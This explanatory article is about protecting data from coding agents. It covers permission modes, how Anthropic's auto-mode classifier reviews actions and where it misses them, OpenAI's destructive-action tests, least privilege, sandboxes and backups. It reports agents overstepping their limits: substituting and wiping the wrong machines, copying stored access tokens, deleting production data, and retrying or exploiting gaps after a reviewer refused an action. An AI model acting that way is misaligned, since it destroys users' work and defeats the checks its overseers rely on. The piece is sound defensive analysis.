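Most coding agents can ask a person to approve an action before it runs. In Claude Code, Anthropic lets users choose how often this happens by switching between modes:

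| Mode | What happens before an action |
|---|---|
| Manual | The user approves each command and file change |
| acceptEdits | File edits go ahead, but most commands still need approval |
| plan | The agent proposes a plan and changes nothing until the user accepts it |
| auto | A second model allows or blocks the action |
| bypassPermissions | Nothing, and the action runs |

Antigravity's Turbo mode, which Tassos M was using when the agent wiped his D: drive, matches the last row. Codex has a preset between the extremes. According to OpenAI's documentation, the agent works freely in its own folder but needs approval to edit files elsewhere, use the network, or make any call to a connected app that the app labels as destructive. That label helps only if the agent goes through the app. PocketOS's agent sent its deletion request to Railway with curl, so the request would have had no label.

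Users can also write rules that block particular commands. Claude Code applies these rules in every mode, even bypassPermissions. But if a rule matches only the text of a command, an agent can easily get around it by accident. A rule against `rmdir` would not block `rd`, which does the same thing, or the Python script that deleted 48,218 files in September.

On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most subscription plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) justifies the change largely on the grounds that people pay little attention to permission prompts. In October the company announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps.

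### How carefully people read prompts

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't reading the prompts, because if one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of them. Users reject 39% of Claude's plans, which suggests that they can be critical when a question seems worth their time. But people also reject plans because they prefer a different approach, so the two rates don't measure the same thing.

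An experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment, and at some point the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Approving the prompt ran nothing harmful. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, and its figures imply these results:

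| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%. Adding a tester as a second reviewer after auto mode would have stopped only six more. Testers also got worse as a session went on, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

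The testers weren't risking their own data, so a developer working on a live database would probably be more careful. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to want this result. But even if real developers were three times as attentive, they would still approve more than half of such commands.

Many users no longer see permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in bypassPermissions mode, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. About half have written rules that automatically allow some shell commands. Many of these rules allow any Python or Node program, which is nearly the same as allowing everything, because a program in either language can delete files or run other commands.

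Even a careful reader can also miss the danger when the prompt shows only a command. Grigorev read `terraform destroy` and thought it was reasonable, and the path in the June 2026 Cursor case was correct as written. A more useful prompt would show what the command would affect, such as "14 resources, including the database courses-prod, last backup 21 hours ago". The harness or the cloud provider would have to look this up, because an agent that is wrong about the target would describe it wrongly.

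### A classifier instead of a person

In auto mode, a model called a classifier, rather than a person, decides whether to allow an action. Actions that only read data go ahead without review, as do edits to files in the project, which users can inspect and reverse through version control. The classifier reviews everything else, including shell commands and changes to files outside the project.

The classifier reviews an action in up to two stages. It first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it blocks the action, it considers the same information again, reasoning at length before deciding. The agent receives any final refusal as a tool result, with an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

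Anthropic published error rates for an early version, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the classifier:

| Test | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary work | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions in which Claude overstepped | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

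The 17% is the most relevant figure here, but with only 52 cases the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The second stage more than doubles the share of dangerous actions that get through while removing most of the false alarms, which matter because dangerous actions are rare. If ten actions in 10,000 were dangerous, the full system would block about eight of them, along with about 40 harmless ones. A person who received 48 alerts, 40 of them false, might soon stop reading them, whereas an agent usually needs to make only one more attempt after a false alarm.

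In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's explanations, so an agent that is sure it is working in staging can't pass that belief on to the classifier. But the harness also removes tool results, mainly to keep out malicious instructions hidden in them, so the classifier can't check the belief either. Anthropic acknowledges that if an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't tell whether a tool returned it or the agent made it up.

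Auto mode would therefore probably have helped in some of the documented cases more than in others:

- At PocketOS, the agent met a login problem and used a token from an unrelated file. Anthropic gives a very similar search for tokens as an example of what the classifier should block, so it might have stopped the agent before its belief about staging mattered.
- At DataTalks.Club, the classifier would have read the command that unpacked the archive and then `terraform destroy`, but not the list of resources in the state file. It might have blocked such a broad deletion anyway, unless it took Grigorev's request to remove the duplicates as consent.
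- In the June Cursor case, the deletion command named an empty folder that the agent had just moved. To see the danger, the classifier would have had to work out how PowerShell and cmd.exe would each parse the quotation marks.

Anthropic has since started giving the classifier the repository's current status before a Git command that could discard unsaved changes. The same approach would suit databases, where a row count and the server name would expose many mistakes.

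Later tests of auto mode have been favourable. The safety company Apollo Research tested it with synthetic attacks, and the share that auto mode missed fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made changes. Anthropic also studied real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users choose their own mode and may do so differently for risky work. A model also graded the harm.

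A refusal works only if the agent accepts it. Codex has a similar reviewer called Auto-review, and OpenAI tested what its models do after a refusal. When GPT-5.6 Sol disobeyed, it mostly retried a very similar command, but in 0.3% of runs it exploited gaps in a badly configured reviewer. GPT-6 Astra did neither. Both models were worse at respecting obstacles in the working environment, such as "access denied" errors. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around them in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of these situations were low-stakes, but the Windows deletions show that working around an obstacle can be destructive when the agent has misread it.

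### Training models not to destroy data

OpenAI also trains its models to avoid destructive actions. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that simple requests such as "clean the folder" can lead to commands that wipe out work. OpenAI's Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered edits a user had made during the run. An agent in this position has outdated beliefs about the files and may mistake the user's changes for errors.

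To reduce this, OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex alongside a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded it for leaving them alone. It then built a test that measures how well a model preserves such changes. The scores come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026):

| Model | Score for avoiding destructive actions |
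|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 (0.88 when OpenAI measured it again) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 |

The new training produced a large gain, but GPT-5.6 lost part of it. OpenAI had given the earlier models extra instructions to be cautious, both in the test and in its products, and dropped them for GPT-5.6 so that the model could work more independently. OpenAI describes Sol's score as slightly below GPT-5.5's, but the failure rate rose from about 12% for GPT-5.5 to 17% for Sol, an increase of more than 40%. The tasks are deliberately difficult, so neither figure is the failure rate in ordinary use.

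A model can also do well on this test without being very useful. OpenAI reports a combined score for finishing the task and destroying nothing, and GPT-5.5 and Sol both scored 0.44. Each model therefore left the user's data alone but didn't complete the work correctly in roughly 40% of runs.

OpenAI found worse behaviour in internal use. One user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers that run on a shared server), identified by name. Sol couldn't find them where it looked, so it substituted three others, stopped the programs running on them and removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that this might have destroyed unsaved work. This account comes from a summary by OpenAI's monitoring system, not a full log. OpenAI says such behaviour is rare but advises people to supervise the model when it writes code, especially over long runs.

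Astra caused no destructive outcomes in OpenAI's tests in office software, but those tests don't involve conflicting edits. Their results therefore can't be added to the table, and they don't show whether Astra would score above 0.83.

The deletions of personal folders by GPT-5.6 also depended on users' settings. In the post that Willison quotes, Thibault Sottiaux said they happened most commonly when the user had given Codex full access without a sandbox or Auto-review. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* reports this as "almost always", which is stronger than what he wrote. He was describing a handful of reports, but it makes sense that the same mistake does more damage where nothing blocks it.

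### Narrow access

Prompts, classifiers and training all try to make a harmful action less likely. Least privilege limits how much harm an action can do, by giving a program only the access that its task requires. It could have helped in several of the production losses:

| Case | Narrower access | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | A token valid only in staging | Railway rejects a request to delete the production volume |
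| Supabase | A database account that can read live tables but not change them | Prisma fails when it tries to empty them |
| DataTalks.Club | An account that can delete only the new site's resources | AWS refuses to delete the course database |

In each case the server accepts or rejects the request based on the credential, so the agent's belief makes no difference. A rejection can also help the agent notice its mistake. If it thinks it is deleting a staging volume and its staging token doesn't work there, it has good reason to reconsider whether the volume is in staging.

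Access limits have to match how the data is actually stored. If PocketOS's staging and production environments shared a volume, as the agent's confession suggests, a staging token might have been valid for that volume, including the production data. Separating the environments would then have required separate volumes as well as separate tokens. Replit introduced a similar separation for its databases.

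An agent with a narrow credential may also look for a broader one. In another of OpenAI's internal cases, a job on a remote machine couldn't read its files. GPT-5.6 Sol searched hidden folders for stored access tokens and copied them across, although the user had asked it only to keep the job running. A production key is therefore a risk wherever the agent can read it, even if nobody has told the agent about it. It is safer to keep such keys on a different machine, or to issue keys that expire when the task ends.

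Narrowing an agent's access takes work, because someone has to decide in advance what the task requires. Grigorev's agent needed to create and remove cloud resources. Limiting it to the new site's resources would have required labelling them and writing a policy, even though the site was small and he had put it in the existing project to save a few dollars a month.

### Sandboxes and deletion protection

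A sandbox applies the same idea to the computer the agent runs on. When Codex runs on a user's machine, it uses the operating system's security features to confine commands. According to OpenAI, commands by default can change files only in the current workspace and can't reach the network. In the cloud version, the agent works in an isolated container.

Letting an agent change files only in its workspace is a particularly good defence against commands that software misreads. The operating system checks the location that a program actually tries to change, however many shells have parsed the path first. If the workspace is one project folder, a command that ends up pointing at the root of the drive can still delete the project, but it can't delete the rest of the drive.

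Real tasks often extend beyond the workspace. The Cursor user in June had asked the agent to move a folder from the desktop to another drive. A workspace-only sandbox should block that, so the user would have had to lift the restriction. Codex lets users do this one command at a time, by approving a run without the sandbox after the command fails inside it. But the request arrives just when the user wants the command to work, so it is as easy to approve without thinking as any other prompt.

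The same problem arises with network access. OpenAI first launched the cloud version of Codex without internet access, but users asked for a choice because agents often need to download software. Users can now list the sites an agent may contact. Without network access, PocketOS's agent couldn't have sent its request to Railway. But a developer who wanted the agent to manage staging on Railway would have put Railway on the list, and the deletion would have gone through. A sandbox can't replace a properly limited token, because it controls only which services the agent can reach, not what the agent can do there.

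Deletion protection is a setting on a cloud resource that makes the provider refuse to delete it until someone turns the setting off. Grigorev switched it on after his loss. It helps when an agent mistakes one resource for another, because the refusal is a sign that someone wanted to keep the resource. If the agent's credential can also change the setting, though, the protection is just another obstacle of the kind that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around in most of OpenAI's tests. Only an account that the agent can't use should have permission to turn it off.

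### Getting the data back

All these controls require someone to anticipate the mistake, at least roughly. Undo works even for mistakes nobody thought of, provided it covers the data the agent damaged.

| Method | What it restores | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Version control, such as Git | Files as of the last saved version | Nobody saved the file, or the agent deleted the history too |
| A checkpoint made by the agent's tool | What the tool recorded before a step | The agent changed something that the tool doesn't record |
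| A database snapshot | The database at a fixed time | The data are newer, or deleting the database deletes its snapshots |
| Delayed deletion | Anything the user deleted recently | Nobody notices before the delay runs out |
| A backup stored elsewhere | The data as of the last copy | The copy is old, or restoring it doesn't work |

A copy is worth much less if one action can destroy both it and the original. Let $D$ be the event that the agent deletes the data and $B$ the event that the backup is also unusable. The chance of a permanent loss is

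$$P(D \text{ and } B) = P(D) \times P(B \mid D)$$

If a backup in a different account fails once in 100 times, regardless of what happens to the original, it makes permanent loss 100 times less likely. If deleting the original always deletes the backup too, $P(B \mid D)$ is 1 and the backup gives no protection from deletion. As far as DataTalks.Club and PocketOS could tell, they were in this situation, and they recovered only because their providers happened to have other copies. The developer who lost 48,218 files had a similar problem because most of the Git history was inside the folder that the script emptied. Uploading the history to another machine would have preserved every saved version.

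Backups should therefore be stored where the agent's credentials don't work. They should also be recent (PocketOS's copy was three months old), and someone should occasionally try restoring one.

Delayed deletion helps if people discover the mistake in time. Railway's 48 hours would have been ample for Crane, who knew about the deletion almost immediately. A company that lost data on a Friday afternoon and noticed on Monday morning would be too late. A longer delay increases storage costs and keeps personal data that someone may have a legal duty to delete.

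Another way to undo an agent's work is to ask the agent to do it. OpenAI tested this after long runs in which a simulated user had also been working in the same files. The agent had to reverse all its own changes and leave the user's work intact. The scores are from the GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 cards:

| Model | Reversed its changes perfectly | Preserved the user's work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.09 | 0.18 |
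| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

The improvement is impressive, but GPT-5.5 still failed about half the time on these difficult cases. To reverse its own changes, an agent needs an accurate record of what it did, which it may no longer have after a long run. GPT-5.3-Codex did worst at this task despite scoring well on avoiding destructive actions, so a model that is careful with other people's edits isn't necessarily good at reversing its own.

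Restoring a saved copy is more reliable but less selective. Replit's rollback discarded everything since the checkpoint, including any work the user wanted to keep. Developers can avoid this tradeoff by giving the agent a separate copy of the project and merging its changes only when they are satisfied with them. If they aren't, they can delete the copy without losing their own work. This works well for code but less well for a live database, because customers keep changing it.

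### Actions that nobody can take back

A backup cannot recall a sent email or a password posted in public, which someone may already have copied. The sender of a wrong message can send a correction, and a shop can refund a mistaken payment, but these steps only reduce the harm. Even a full recovery of data can come too late to prevent harm. Railway recovered PocketOS's data the day after people had arrived to collect their cars, which was too late to help them.

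A delay can make some of these actions reversible for a while. An email program can hold messages for ten minutes before sending them, which works like delayed deletion. The agents in AI Village that tried to email about 300 charities and journalists could have written drafts for a person to send.

OpenAI relies partly on confirmation for such actions, training its models to follow a policy on when to stop and ask the user, for example before some messages and purchases. In the office tests for the Astra card, this policy worked better for deletions than for messages. OpenAI found that it prevented all of GPT-5.6 Sol's destructive outcomes but cut its unauthorised messages to outsiders only from 12.9% to 8.4%. For Astra, unauthorised messages fell from 1.7% to 1.4%. The tests are deliberately adversarial, but the weaker result for messages is worrying because they are so hard to undo.

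Developers could also require a person's approval only for actions that can't be undone. Users would then see far fewer prompts and might read the ones that remained. But this works only if actions are classified correctly, and the agent is a poor choice to classify them. Replit's agent believed that a recoverable database was permanently lost, and an agent could just as easily believe in a backup that doesn't exist. The system that holds the data is better placed to check whether it can restore them.

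### Convenience, and controls that people turn off

Restrictions add work and can slow teams down. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but demanding to maintain, because each new thing the agent needs to do requires more configuration. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineering manager at Garner Health describes maintaining lists of approved commands by hand as tedious. Anthropic says that customers on business plans who adopted auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, though some of that may be because the most active teams adopted it first.

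Anthropic points to inattention and also argues that people turn off controls that annoy them. If dangerous actions are equally common in all sessions, the share a control stops overall is the share of sessions in which it is on multiplied by the share it stops when on. If prompts are on in 75% of sessions and users catch 13.6% of dangerous actions, as the testers did, prompts stop about 10% overall. A perfect control that only one user in ten tolerated would stop about the same share. Auto mode, which stops 89% when on, would stop about 45% overall even if it were off in half of all sessions.

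The argument is sound, and the number of sessions in bypass mode supports it, but that doesn't prove that those users will switch to auto mode. People who had already chosen another default in Claude Code kept it and saw at most one message inviting them to switch, so many of the riskiest sessions may be unchanged. The argument also suits Anthropic's commercial interests, because its product is more attractive when it interrupts users less.

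Users mainly turn off controls that get in their way. They have little reason to turn off a 48-hour delay on deletions, because they notice it only when they need it. The same is true of backups in a separate account and, most of the time, of a token that works only in staging. These controls take some money or an hour to set up, but they don't depend on anyone's patience at the end of a long session.

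### Dividing the responsibility

After most of the production losses, people argued about who was to blame. It is more useful to ask who could have prevented the loss most cheaply, and the answer differs from one control to another:

| Party | What it is best placed to do |
|---|---|
| Model developer | Train the model to stop at a refusal, leave other people's credentials alone and ask before irreversible actions |
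| Tool maker | Pass commands on correctly, sandbox them by default and show what an action will affect |
| Cloud provider | Delay deletions, keep backups apart from the data and offer tokens with narrow permissions |
| User | Decide which credentials the agent can reach and keep an independent copy of anything irreplaceable |

Companies tend to leave much of this to the user. OpenAI tells users to supervise its coding agents, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. Anthropic's experiment suggests that the typical reviewer misses most dangerous commands. The advice is still reasonable if it means studying a few important changes closely rather than clicking through 50 prompts. It is much less reasonable as grounds for leaving out other protections.

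The cloud provider is in the strongest position because its protections work whichever model or tool sends the request, and also when a person makes the mistake. An employee with PocketOS's token could have deleted the same volume by mistake. The provider can't tell a mistaken deletion from an intended one, so delaying deletions suits it better than refusing them.

Tool makers have a special duty to people who aren't programmers, because the default settings are the only controls those users have. Neither Gupta nor Lemkin, for example, was likely to write a deny rule or configure a sandbox. Cursor nevertheless left its Windows users without a sandbox.
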